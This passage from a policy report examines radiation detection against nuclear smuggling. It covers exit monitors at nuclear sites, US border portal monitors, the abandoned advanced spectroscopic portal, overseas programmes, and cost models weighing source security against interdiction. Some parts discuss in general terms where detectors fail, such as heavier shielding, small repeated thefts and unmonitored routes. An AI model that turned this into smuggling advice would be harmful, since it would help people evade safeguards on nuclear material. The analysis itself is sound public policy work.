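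An hour is far too long for routine screening. The American X-ray programme aimed for each machine to process 40 containers an hour, so matching one X-ray machine would take 40 muon scanners. Muon scanning makes more sense as a second check on suspicious containers, since unloading one by hand can also take hours. American customs has issued a draft request for proposals for a muon system to complement its X-ray machines, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Issues Draft RFP For Muon Detection System*. *SilentBorder2* (Barnes, 2026) describes a new three-year project in Europe to build a compact artificial source of muons, which should shorten the scans but would lose the advantage of using only natural radiation.

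### Why a plant's exit is easier

US rules require that every person, package and vehicle be searched when leaving an area where nuclear material is in use, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The site must also have barriers that channel everyone to a few exits. A thief can avoid the detector at an exit only by getting through a wall, whereas a smuggler may be able to avoid one at the border by crossing somewhere else.

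Conditions for detection are also much better at the exit. A person can walk within arm's reach of a doorway detector and stand still until it has finished counting. Staff can put the detector where the background is low and steady, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises remeasuring the background at least every 15 minutes. Compared with the road crossing in the earlier example, halving the distance, counting for four times as long and cutting the background to a quarter would improve the ratio of extra counts to random variation by factors of 4, 2 and 2, or 16 in total. The same detector could then find an object that gives off one sixteenth as much radiation.

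Alarms are also easier to interpret at nuclear plants, which rarely handle the ceramics and other mildly radioactive goods that cause nuisance alarms at borders. Weber and Enders therefore consider cheap plastic detectors a good choice for plants. If an alarm sounds, guards can ask the person to walk through again and then search them.

At a facility's exit, a metal detector beside the radiation detector can reveal shielding. Border officers can't use one in the same way because trucks and containers are made of metal. The commission recommends setting the facility's metal detector to catch a thief who carries out small, shielded amounts over many trips, before the next stock-take shows that anything is missing.

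HEU is difficult to detect at the exit. It takes far more HEU than plutonium to set off a typical monitor, and the commission's test asks for only a 50% chance of detecting a small sample, partly because proving a higher chance takes many more trials. Weber and Enders calculate that a site can demonstrate a 50% chance with 14 detections in 20 trials, but would need 99 in 100 to demonstrate 95%.

Having to make several trips can greatly raise a thief's risk of being caught, even if each trip has only a 50% chance of detection. If those chances were independent, a thief would get through ten trips undetected only about once in a thousand attempts. The 1992 thief at Luch removed HEU in many small amounts, so a working exit monitor might have given the guards many chances to catch him. But the trips are not really independent, because a monitor that misses an amount for being too small will probably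 miss the same amount the next day. The site then has to rely on its accounts and on other staff to notice the theft.

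## Radiation detectors at borders: what was built and how well it worked

Radiation is harder to detect at a border crossing than at a plant's exit, and border crossings have far more traffic. After September 2001 the United States set out to screen everything entering the country for radiation without causing delays. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) put the daily traffic at about 64,000 containers, 365,000 vehicles and 1.1 million people. At San Ysidro in California, drivers coming from Mexico sometimes waited two and a half hours even before radiation screening began. The port director estimated that another 20 seconds per vehicle would add 60 to 90 minutes to that wait, because each driver also has to wait for everyone ahead.

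### A container's way through an American port

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses electronic shipping data to pick out containers that look risky before they arrive. At seaports, officers X-ray those containers, check them with a handheld radiation detector, and usually open any that still look suspicious. Sabatino (2026), a CBP official, told Congress that most of the agency's large imaging machines are in secondary inspection areas. The machines therefore mainly examine traffic that officers have already singled out, so their value against nuclear smuggling depends heavily on how well officers choose.

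Portal monitors cover far more of the traffic. Trucks, cars and containers generally pass through one on the way in, and an alarm sends the vehicle to a second inspection. A second monitor there confirms the radiation, and an officer holds an identification device against the sides of the container to find out what is emitting it. This inspection typically takes about 15 minutes. If the reading is unclear, the officer sends it to CBP's laboratory service, whose scientists have better software. If the reading suggests a nuclear threat, officers clear the area and call the same scientists.

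The handheld devices are a weak point because they are small compared with a container. In 2006 GAO found that CBP's rules did not require officers to open a container even when a scan from outside could not explain the alarm. At one of the country's busiest commercial crossings, officers already opened and entered trailers, and their managers reported little effect on traffic. In covert tests at two land crossings in December 2005, the monitors detected GAO's radioactive sources, but officers let both loads into the country.

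### Fewer monitors than planned

By December 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had installed 670 portal monitors and handed out more than 19,000 portable detectors. The government had spent about $286 million on this equipment in five years. DHS planned to have a total of 3,034 portal monitors in place by September 2009, at a cost of $1.3 billion.

GAO considered both the date and the price unrealistic. To meet the date, DHS would have had to install about 52 monitors a month, but in 2005 it averaged about 22. GAO expected the programme to cost $342 million more than planned, but thought the overrun could be anywhere from $88 million to $596 million.

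Each monitor cost $49,000 to $60,000, but installing one cost roughly $200,000. Many of the delays were bureaucratic. The contractor received its money for fiscal 2005 in September, the last month of that fiscal year, because several offices had to approve the spending plan before Congress saw it. Some port operators feared that screening would slow their business, and DHS preferred to negotiate with them. Nobody had found a good way to inspect trains leaving the seaports, and an alarm from one wagon could hold up the whole train.

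DHS never came close to deploying the 3,034 monitors originally planned. It had 1,250 in October 2020, according to *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). Marine Link, a shipping news site, puts the number at about 1,300. The smaller fleet still handles heavy traffic. CBP screened about 24.3 million containers in fiscal 2011, according to DHS OIG (2013). That is roughly 67,000 a day, slightly more than arrived each day in 2006, so the original plan may have called for more monitors than the ports needed.

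No American portal monitor is publicly known to have caught smuggled highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Perhaps nobody has tried to bring any through a monitored crossing, the monitors have deterred smugglers, or a load has got through unnoticed. The number of containers screened is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

### The cost of harmless alarms

When tiles or other harmless cargo set off a nuisance alarm, officers have to inspect the container a second time. If a port handles 10,000 containers a day and 1% of them set off nuisance alarms, officers have to do 100 second inspections a day. The table shows how this workload changes with the alarm rate, assuming each inspection takes 15 minutes.

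| Case | Alarm rate | Second inspections a day | Inspection time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive setting | 0.5% | 50 | 12.5 hours |
| Starting case | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| More sensitive setting | 3% | 300 | 75 hours |
| Starting case with a tenth of the alarms | 0.1% | 10 | 2.5 hours |

The workload is realistic, although the rates are invented. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) states that CBP officials reported up to about 600 harmless alarms a day at Los Angeles and Long Beach. At 15 minutes each, 600 inspections would take 150 hours.

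Real smuggling is so rare that almost every alarm is harmless. If one container of nuclear material passed through the port in the example every ten years, officers in the starting case would deal with about 365,000 harmless alarms for each real one. An officer could work an entire career there without seeing a real one, and would reasonably expect the next alarm to come from harmless cargo such as tiles.

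A port can reduce this workload by making its monitors less sensitive, at the risk of missing HEU. Better software can reduce this trade-off by learning what ordinary cargo looks like. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) describes a machine-learning program that CBP had added to at least 60 monitors at seaports. CBP officials said it cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port.

This software is probably the most useful recent improvement to the system because it works on monitors already in place. But the tenfold figure comes from CBP and covers only one port. It also measures only harmless alarms, which would fall too if the monitors became less sensitive. The software's designers also meant it to make the monitors more sensitive to real threats, but the figure doesn't show whether they succeeded.

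U.S. Customs and Border Protection wanted to control the radiation-screening lanes at its busiest ports from a central room, so that officers could do other work until an alarm sounded. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that upgraded monitors at some of those ports still produced too many nuisance alarms for central control to work.

### The advanced spectroscopic portal

In 2005 DHS set up the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office to develop and buy detection equipment. Its main project was the advanced spectroscopic portal, a monitor that would identify the source of the radiation while the vehicle drove through. With such a monitor, a truckload of tiles could pass without a second inspection. The office also hoped it would miss fewer real threats.

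The new monitor cost about $377,000, nearly seven times as much as the $55,000 plastic one, according to a second GAO report, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006). In July 2006 DHS awarded three companies contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over five years. In the analysis it used to justify the purchase, the office assumed that the monitors would correctly identify HEU 95% of the time. In tests in Nevada the year before, the three companies' prototypes had identified it only 70% to 88% of the time, even when nothing was disguising the uranium. Officials told GAO that the technology would improve, but did not say when or how.

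The analysis had other faults that favoured the new monitor. The office assumed a price for the plastic monitors more than twice what CBP usually paid. It also counted the savings from fewer unnecessary inspections but left out the cost of failing to detect a real threat, even though the new monitor was meant to prevent a nuclear attack.

Congress blocked full-scale purchases of the new monitors until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that they would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". DHS wrote the certification criteria itself in July 2008. The new monitors had to send at least 80% fewer harmless loads for further inspection than the plastic ones, but they needed only some improvement in detecting highly enriched uranium at the existing alarm settings.

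Those settings were based on the assumption that smugglers would use only light shielding. Officials who helped choose them told GAO that they had based this assumption on what the plastic monitors could detect and had not analysed what smugglers could do. The new monitor could therefore pass the test and still miss material behind heavier shielding.

The 2008 tests were much better than the previous round. In 2007 the manufacturers could adjust their machines after practice runs with the same radioactive materials used in the formal trials. In 2008 the testers kept the manufacturers out, and CBP officers operated the handheld devices as they would at a port. In Nevada the new monitors detected some nuclear materials better than the plastic ones when the shielding was close to the level assumed in the settings. With slightly less shielding, both kinds often detected the material, and with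 somewhat more, both had difficulty. The office did not test heavier shielding because it already knew that neither kind could detect material through it.

The next step was to try the monitors on real traffic. Their main strength was supposed to be reducing the number of vehicles sent to second inspection. One manufacturer had fallen months behind because of serious faults. CBP installed the other's machine but suspended the trial in February 2009, after two weeks, because the machine was sending more vehicles to second inspection than the old equipment did.

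GAO also wanted DHS to finish computer simulations before making a decision. Testers can't put HEU into commercial cargo at a working port, but they can record the radiation from real containers and add the signal from nuclear material to the recording. The office had collected about 7,000 usable recordings but planned to finish the simulations only after the secretary had decided. It had also not paid for the analysis that might have made the plastic monitors more sensitive, probably at far lower cost.

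By then GAO estimated the lifetime cost of a standard cargo model, including installation, at $822,000, compared with $308,000 for a plastic one. Whether the extra $514,000 was worthwhile would have depended on the port. If the monitors had met the 80% target, they could have saved up to 120 hours of inspections a day at Los Angeles and Long Beach, but would have saved only 24 minutes a day at a quiet crossing with two harmless alarms daily.

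Reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and GAO found that the costs of the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) radiation monitors outweighed the benefits, according to Defense Daily's *Outside Reviewers See Few Positives in ASP Program*. A senior official later told Defense Daily that DHS would probably not buy the monitors and had not scheduled the final tests. The department gave up the programme in 2011, after spending more than $280 million on it.

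GAO also criticised the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office for devoting much of its effort to better equipment for crossings that already had detectors, while gaps remained elsewhere along the border. This criticism would have applied even if the monitor had worked perfectly, because a smuggler who could choose where to cross could use those gaps. Monitors at official crossings were probably easier to plan and count than defences between them.

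### Detectors abroad and the law on scanning every container

The United States also paid for detectors in other countries, where they could catch material closer to the theft. The Energy Department's Second Line of Defense programme began at Russian border crossings in 1998. GAO reported that American agencies had spent about $178 million on detection equipment for 36 countries by the end of fiscal 2005. It warned that corruption among border officials and poor maintenance could undermine the work, much as they threatened the upgrades at Russian nuclear sites.

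The Megaports Initiative, which started in 2003, extended the programme to large seaports. The United States supplied the monitors and training, and the host country's officers ran the equipment. GAO reported in 2012 that 42 of a planned 100 ports were complete and that the initiative had cost about $850 million by the end of 2011. That is about $20 million per completed port, although some of the money had gone to unfinished ports. The administration then proposed cutting the initiative's budget by about 85% and spending most of the rest on maintaining the existing ports.

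In 2007, Congress passed a law requiring foreign ports, by July 2012, to scan every container bound for the United States with both radiation detectors and imaging machines before loading it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could postpone the deadline by two years at a time for reasons such as unsuitable equipment or serious delays to trade.

Trials soon showed how difficult it would be to scan every container bound for the United States. At three fairly small ports, CBP and its partners scanned between 54% and 86% of the U.S.-bound containers, according to GAO. At the much larger ports of Hong Kong and Busan, they scanned no more than 5% on average. In 2009 Janet Napolitano, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, told the Senate that the equipment would cost about $8 million for each of more than 2,100 shipping lanes at over 700 ports. That comes to nearly $17 billion, not including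 the cost of staff to operate the equipment.

Napolitano postponed the deadline in 2012, and later secretaries kept renewing the extension. Congress has left the requirement in place, but no administration has met it. CBP instead uses shipping data to choose which containers to scan abroad.

### An ageing fleet and a dismantled office

Most American monitors date from after 2001 and need a lot of upkeep. From fiscal 2018 to 2020, DHS spent about $111 million maintaining, moving, improving and retiring them, roughly $30,000 per monitor per year.

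In 2022 the DHS inspector general found that the department could not be sure all its radiation monitors still worked properly. CBP tracked how much of the time each monitor was available, but an available monitor can still fail to detect radiation, and the machines could not warn officers when this happened. Officers were supposed to check the monitors regularly, but some ports had left the check out of their local procedures. CBP had examined 1,095 detector panels for wear in 2018 and had not done so again. It ordered ports to carry out the regular checks in January 2021, during the audit. DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendations but complained that the report ignored the programme's successes.

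Part of the trouble was that the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which had replaced the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, managed the buying and upgrading of the monitors, while CBP used them in the lanes. The two had no agreed maintenance plan. CWMD offered to analyse the worn panels if CBP supplied the data, but CBP declined. In 2013 the DHS OIG had already recommended putting a single office in charge.

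In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security expected its replacement radiation monitors to produce up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the old ones. By 2022 its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was planning to install 216 of them, at a lifetime cost of $255 million to $293 million, but they were more than three years late. According to officials at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the new monitors had produced more nuisance alarms in recent tests than the old ones did. CBP estimated that the extra alarms would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary inspections per monitor per day.

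CBP officials blamed requirements to detect threats they considered improbable. CWMD replied that CBP had approved those requirements in 2020, along with a permitted nuisance alarm rate nearly double the existing fleet's. Both agencies hoped the machine-learning software would help, but it would have to learn from the new monitors after installation. GAO later reported that CWMD had dropped a planned second phase of replacements and was continuing with the first. HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program* carried an announcement to industry that work on a new, modular generation of monitors had stopped.

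On 30 April 2026 Congress broke up the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) through the department's annual funding law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which answers the alarms, now also buys the equipment. It received $36 million for large detection systems and $4 million to support the portal monitors. The research went to the department's science directorate, and a programme that equips city police with detectors went to its disaster agency. The office's head from 2023 to 2025 had argued against closing it in an opinion article in The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, which called it small but vital.

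Putting CBP in charge should make it harder to buy monitors that the officers don't want. But CBP has to keep traffic moving, so it may care more about nuisance alarms than about rare threats. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to look for gaps in the whole system. In July 2025, CWMD completed a procedure for doing this every year, but Congress dismantled CWMD nine months later. Its work on risk and the overall design of the detection system has passed to the office of the secretary.

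For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $21 million for a limited number of new portal monitors, as well as money to install some it had already bought for railway crossings, according to the consultancy CT Strategies (2026). DHS is trying to stop its large scanners at land crossings from interfering with the monitors. It tested a fix at a factory in December 2025 and planned a trial at a busy crossing on the Mexican border by the end of 2026. If the trial succeeds, CBP expects to start installing the fix in 2028, according to GAO.

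### Spending on detectors and on source security

American budgets do not fully separate spending on source security from interdiction, but some of the larger items can be compared. The table does not adjust for inflation, and the yearly figures for detectors are averages.

| Programme | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectors** | | | |
| Monitors and portable detectors at US ports | 2000–2005 | $286 million | $57 million |
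| Megaports | 2003–2011 | $850 million | About $100 million |
| Advanced spectroscopic portal | 2005–2011 | Over $280 million | About $45 million |
| Upkeep and improvement of US monitors | Fiscal 2018–2020 | $111 million | $37 million |
| **Source security** | | | |
| Upgrades at former Soviet material sites | 1997 | | $113 million |
| All programmes to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction abroad | Mid-2000s | | About $1 billion |
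| Security at the Energy Department's own sites | 2012 | | $1.8 billion |

Source security appears to have received considerably more money. Even if all four detector programmes had run in the same year, they would have cost about $240 million, less than a quarter of the $1 billion spent on programmes dealing with weapons abroad. But only part of that $1 billion protected nuclear material, and the detector figures leave out officers' wages and the X-ray machines, which CBP would need for drugs and other contraband anyway. Scanning every container abroad would have made detection the larger expense, since the equipment alone would have cost as much as about 17 years of those overseas programmes.

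Using Bunn's estimate of the loss from a successful theft, the original $1.3 billion plan for American ports would have paid for itself with about a 1-in-900 chance of stopping a single load of nuclear material. Whether securing material at its source was a better investment depends on what else the money could have bought. Removing the fresh fuel from Vinca cost less than $10 million, while DHS spent at least 28 times as much on a portal monitor it never put into service.

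The 2027 request for portal monitors would have paid for two operations the size of the 2002 one at Vinca, but few such bargains remain. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still includes money for converting reactors and for diluting and removing highly enriched uranium.

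## What interdiction adds: the case for layers

Few cheap removals are left, so another dollar spent at the source may now buy less than it did in 2002. That makes it more important to know what interdiction can add. The best-known case for interdiction is *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), by Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Levi argued that only a broad defence with many layers could be effective, while most other writers concentrated on securing weapons and material.

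Security at the source came first among Levi's recommendations, according to *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's 2008 review of Levi's book. But Levi thought other analysts had planned for a perfect terrorist, and had therefore dismissed any defence that such a terrorist could evade.

### What guards cannot reach

Levi agreed with Allison's aim of guarding nuclear material like the gold in Fort Knox, but saw two obstacles. Operators often ship HEU and plutonium between sites, while the gold hardly ever moves. Some countries have also never made a physical inventory of their nuclear material, whereas the keepers of the gold know exactly how much they have.

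Guards also can't protect material that is already missing, such as the HEU that disappeared from Sukhumi. In Bunn's model, black-market purchases account for 30% of successful acquisitions before the security upgrades and 32% after. Only interdiction and counterterrorism can stop a group from using material that thieves already hold.

Nobody knows how much nuclear material is missing. In 2009, Bunn counted 18 confirmed cases. That would mean about 20 thefts in all if the authorities had caught nine in ten, but about 180 if they had caught only one in ten.

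Bunn accepted this part of the argument, writing in 2008 that the world should invest in other lines of defence because some thefts may have gone unnoticed and security at the source will never be perfect. He thought it was still an open question how much to spend on them and where.

### Adding up weak barriers

A plot has to get through every stage, so the defence needs to stop it only once. Ellingsen (2009), in *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, illustrated Levi's point with ten barriers that each stop 10% of plots. Each looks nearly useless alone, but together they stop about 65% of plots, because only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, get past all ten.

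Plotters also make mistakes on their own. In June 2007 a group of highly educated men left two car bombs in central London. Neither exploded, and one car had been towed for illegal parking. Levi called the general principle "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong.

Bunn had cited the drug trade as evidence that smugglers get through, but Levi used it to argue the opposite. He cited American estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35% to 70% chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can accept those odds because he can send a hundred loads and profit from the ones that arrive. At the same odds, a terrorist group with a single bomb's worth of uranium would face a 30% to 65% chance of losing everything. The real chance of stopping nuclear material is probably lower, because police learn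 about drug routes from thousands of shipments a year and would have no such practice with nuclear smuggling.

Ellingsen's 65% also depends on every group being equally likely to fail at each barrier. Suppose instead that half the groups are clumsy and each barrier stops 19% of them, while the other half are skilled and each barrier stops only 1%. The average is still 10% per barrier, but ten barriers now stop 88% of the clumsy groups and 10% of the skilled ones, or only 49% of plots overall.

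A group able to build a nuclear bomb is probably sophisticated. Bunn thought that large, visible detectors at official crossings significantly reduced the risk only from unsophisticated smugglers, such as the confused petty criminals behind most 1990s cases. More capable groups could go around the detectors, bribe officials, or test the system before sending the real shipment.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Allison's testimony to Congress, *The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office* (2005), quoted Sam Nunn's view that getting the material is the hardest step for terrorists and the easiest for governments to stop, and that every later step is easier for the terrorists and harder to stop. The success rates in Bunn's example also rise with each step. Yet Allison called detection an important layer.

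### A detector and the way around it

An adaptive adversary observes the defences and chooses the weakest point, so a detector's value depends on the adversary's alternatives. Suppose officers at a port stop 10% of nuclear shipments, and a new radiation monitor raises this to 50%. Smugglers can also use an unmonitored route, where officers stop only 5%. That route is more difficult, and 20% of the shipments that officers miss fail for other reasons, such as an accident or a treacherous accomplice. A shipment on that route therefore succeeds 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time and fails 24%.

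Before the port had a monitor, a well-informed smuggler would have gone through the port and failed 10% of the time. Once the monitor is installed, the smuggler switches to the other route and fails 24% of the time. The monitor therefore raises the failure rate by 14 percentage points, even though a test at the port would show an improvement of 40 points. The next table adds two more measures to this invented example.

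| Defences | Failure rate at the port | Failure rate on the other route | Failure rate for a smuggler who picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Monitor at the port | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Much better monitor at the port | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| First monitor, plus patrols that stop 25% on the other route | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The much better monitor adds nothing against this smuggler, while the patrols add 16 points. But not every smuggler is so well informed. If a third of smugglers kept using the port after it got the first monitor, the average failure rate would be about 33% instead of 24%.

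Levi argued that forcing smugglers to take a detour can be useful. Ellingsen reported Levi's comparison with baseball, in which a fielder on one side of the ground looks useless alone because the batter can hit the ball to the other side, so the fielder's value depends on who is covering that other side. Similarly, a smuggler who avoids a port's detectors by crossing a land border may run into immigration officers who know nothing about uranium. Bunn agreed that between official crossings it is usually easier to catch the smuggler than to detect the material.

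Thieves choose among storage sites in the same way. If guards at one site would stop 80% of thefts and guards at another would stop 30%, an informed thief goes to the second. Improving the first site's rate to 95% would not affect that thief, but removing the material from the second would raise the thief's chance of failure from 30% to 80%. This is why Bunn wanted governments to deal with the weakest sites first.

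Because adversaries adapt, security improvements made in the wrong place do less good, whether at a site or at a border. Smuggling routes are harder to list than sites, but Bunn wanted planners to study them just as systematically. He asked for an analysis of all an adversary's options, including other routes and bribery, before the United States spent more on scanning every shipping container.

### Informers, stings and police

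Smugglers can go around a detector, but they can't easily avoid dealing with other people, which Bunn identified as their greatest weakness. Buyers and sellers already distrust each other, and anyone else in the chain might inform on the rest. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of talking to the police, a plot with five accomplices has a 23% chance of exposure, and one with ten has a 40% chance.

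The seizures support him. Of the real seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium that Bunn knew of in 2008, radiation detectors had played a part in only one, in Georgia in 2003. Even there, according to one unconfirmed account, Georgian agents were already following the smuggler and had warned the border post. Most of the others happened because of a sting operation or because a conspirator or potential customer went to the police.

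Police work can also fail in embarrassing ways. In 2006, members of organised crime groups told Georgian intelligence about a Russian trying to sell HEU. Agents posing as buyers arrived without cash, and the suspects fled. The authorities eventually seized the uranium. The unit responsible reportedly specialised in nuclear smuggling, and Bunn thought every country likely to be a source or a transit point should have such a unit.

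He also recommended anonymous tip lines, rewards for informers and longer prison sentences. At the time, the maximum penalty in Russia for illegally exporting items that could help make a nuclear weapon was three years, although prosecutors might have been able to add other charges. Many countries had no specific law against nuclear smuggling, and some punished it no more severely than car theft.

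Stings need careful design because they can create the demand they are supposed to expose. According to Potter, Levi considered having governments buy up black-market material to price terrorists out, but saw that this might attract more thieves. He preferred stings aimed at buyers, in which officers pose as sellers. Bunn shared this worry and also wanted governments to publicise their stings, so that real buyers and sellers would trust each other less.

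These methods work best against people who have to deal with strangers. A terrorist group that recruits its own insider and moves the material itself never enters the market, so it won't meet an undercover seller. Bunn expected a nuclear plot to be usually easier to notice than an ordinary one, because the group would have to raise more money, find specialists and buy unusual equipment. But he also reported that American intelligence officials had warned that such a plot might be no more visible than the one behind the September 2001 attacks, which the authorities missed.

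### Discouraging an attempt

A terrorist group that does not fear retaliation may still fear failure. In June 2002 President Bush said that the promise of massive retaliation meant nothing against terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi, 2004) observed that American foreign policy thinkers largely accepted this reasoning. It also cited research suggesting that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, are cautious about tactics, and that their members will risk their lives but not in an operation they expect to fail.

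A simple calculation suggests how much interdiction could add to that fear. Suppose a group could use the same money and people for conventional attacks it is sure it can carry out. In Bunn's example, an attempt at a nuclear attack succeeds 5.6% of the time, so the nuclear plot is the better choice only if the group values a nuclear explosion at least 18 times as highly as the conventional attacks. Interdiction that stops 15% of deliveries raises this threshold to 21, and Bunn's security upgrades raise it to 32.

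Both defences discourage attempts by lowering the overall chance of success, but neither would stop a group that values a nuclear explosion a hundred times as highly. The calculation leaves out the group's dislike of risk, which would raise every threshold. Ellingsen also concluded in a thesis that governments can sometimes steer terrorists away from nuclear plots and towards conventional ones.

This effect is easy to count twice. In *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, John, Dillon and colleagues (2022) showed how to separate it from detection, using invented figures for sniffer dogs at an airport. Without dogs, a bomb attack and a gun attack each have a 5% chance of happening in a year, and the existing checks stop 70% of either kind. With dogs, the chance of a bomb attack falls to 1% and the chance of a gun attack to 4%, and the checks stop 90% of the bombs and 80% of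 the guns. The expected annual loss falls from $44.3 million to $8.6 million, a benefit of $35.7 million before the cost of the dogs.

If the dogs only discouraged attacks, the benefit would be $28.2 million. If they only improved detection, it would be $25.5 million. These add up to far more than $35.7 million, because the dogs can't detect an attack that never happens.

John and colleagues wrote that the dogs would make a gun attack more likely, but in their figures the chance falls. If all four percentage points lost from bomb attacks had moved to gun attacks, the chance of a gun attack would have risen to 9% and the benefit would have been about $28 million. That is more than a fifth below their estimate, though the dogs would still be useful. An estimate for border detectors has the same problem if it assumes that a smuggler who avoids one crossing gives up.

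### When guards and searchers help each other

If the risk of an attack is modeled as a chain of probabilities, source security and interdiction are substitutes, so more of one makes the other less valuable. In Bunn's example, interdiction that stops 15% of deliveries cuts the ten-year risk of an attack by about 4 percentage points if site security hasn't been improved. If security upgrades have already reduced theft, the same interdiction cuts the risk by only about 2.5 points, because fewer stolen loads are in transit. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, even that smaller reduction is worth roughly $100 billion over a decade.

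Source security and interdiction each make the other more valuable when a site raises the alarm quickly. Searchers then know where and when to start. A thief who drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 60 kilometres after one hour. After ten hours the radius is 600 kilometres, and the area to search is a hundred times as large. Border officers who know about a theft can also search far more vehicles and tolerate more false alarms for a few days, which they could not do all year.

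In the next example, which is also invented, searchers recover 40% of thefts that a site reports promptly and 5% of the others.

| Security at the site | Thefts that succeed | Successful thefts reported promptly | Successful thefts recovered | Attempts foiled by the searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Stronger barriers only | 11% | 10% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Stronger barriers and quick alarms | 11% | 80% | 33% | 3.6% |

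Stronger barriers alone halve the searchers' contribution. Adding quick alarms raises it to about twice what it was when security was weak, even though there are fewer thefts to respond to. This works only if the search teams are ready. Bunn wanted an international team that could reach a country within hours of a reported theft. He also thought searchers would have a substantial chance of finding a bomb if they could narrow the area from a whole city to a few blocks.

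Searchers have rarely been warned that material was missing, since almost all the known thefts were discovered only when the material was seized. Spending on accounting and alarms at the sites may therefore do the most for interdiction.

Tracing stolen material to its source also links the two defences, because a government that expects investigators to identify its uranium has a reason to guard it and not to hand it over. The National Academies consider the ability to trace material a deterrent, but it works mainly on governments. The Academies warn that some groups, including Islamic State, seek retaliation in the hope of starting a wider war.

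Bunn cautioned against expecting too much from laboratory analysis. Nuclear material has no equivalent of a DNA match, and its composition is more useful for ruling out possible sources than for proving one, so investigators would need police and intelligence information as well. Threats of punishment could also backfire. After an attack, the United States might urgently need other governments to admit which sites had unexplained losses, and a government that feared blame might keep quiet. The same fear could delay a report of a theft, when a quick alarm would be most useful.

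### Estimating the value of each layer

Ellingsen tried to turn Levi's argument into a rule for spending. In his model, *p* is the chance that a group gets the material and *q* is the chance that it succeeds at everything afterwards. The government wants to minimise its total expected cost:

*expected cost = spending on both defences + p × q × damage from an attack*

Spending at the source lowers *p*, and spending on interdiction lowers *q*. Ellingsen also let better source security lower *q*, to account for early warning. The government should keep adding money to either defence until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected damage.

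As a very rough estimate, Ellingsen supposed that spending $1 billion at the source lowers *p* by three percentage points and that an attack costs $1 trillion. On those figures, further spending at the source is worthwhile if *q* is above 3.3%. In Bunn's example, *q* is 28%. Ellingsen also thought the real figure was probably above 3.3%, and he concluded that governments should spend more on source security.

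The same rule can justify interdiction. If *p* is 20%, as in Bunn's example, $1 billion spent on interdiction pays for itself by lowering *q* by half a percentage point. But to do as much good as $1 billion spent at the source, it would have to stop 15% of the plots that get that far, because cutting *p* from 20% to 17% is a 15% reduction. Ellingsen had no comparable estimate of what interdiction achieves per dollar, and he thought an overall figure would be of little use because the effect depends so much on which measures the money buys.

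In *Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?*, Bakir and von Winterfeldt (2011) studied one layer, the screening of containers and trucks entering the United States. They compared five ten-year plans for radiation monitors, ranging from keeping the existing 1,145 to installing the advanced spectroscopic portal everywhere. They assumed a 20% chance that someone would try to bring a weapon through an official entry point during those ten years. They also assumed that three quarters of attempts would involve a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the rest a nuclear bomb. In their model, a nuclear bomb that got through would work one time in four and cause losses of $2.75 trillion, including the value they put on lives lost.

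They published total expected costs for the first and third plans in the table. The other three totals follow from their inputs.

| Plan | Cost of the monitors | Assumed fall in attempts | Chance of detecting an HEU bomb | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing monitors | $0.3 billion | None | 25% | $24.2 billion |
| Add plastic monitors | $1.2 billion | 10% | 30% | $19.7 billion |
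| Add plastic monitors, with advanced ones for second inspections | $2.2 billion | 15% | 33% | $19.3 billion |
| Use advanced monitors for first inspections at busy ports too | $3.1 billion | 15% | 35% | $19.3 billion |
| Use advanced monitors everywhere | $4.7 billion | 20% | 35% | $19.9 billion |

All four expansions save between $4 billion and $5 billion, and the differences between them are too small to mean much. Bakir and von Winterfeldt described the detection rates as their own rough judgements and said there was no way to estimate the real deterrent effect. Adding only plastic monitors is the best plan if the advanced monitors are no better than the plastic ones at detecting HEU, as GAO suspected, or if the monitors deter nobody.

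More seriously, the calculation leaves out anyone the monitors discourage. In the third plan, the chance of an attempt falls from 20% to 17%, and the study treats the three-point drop as attacks that never happen. If those plotters instead found another way into the country, the new monitors would reduce the total expected cost only if at least half of the diverted attempts failed on the way. On the unmonitored route in the earlier example, only 24% fail. The study therefore makes a reasonable case for using the monitors against smugglers who can't or won't change their plans, but a much weaker one for using them against smugglers who adapt.

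### Whether the threat justifies either expense

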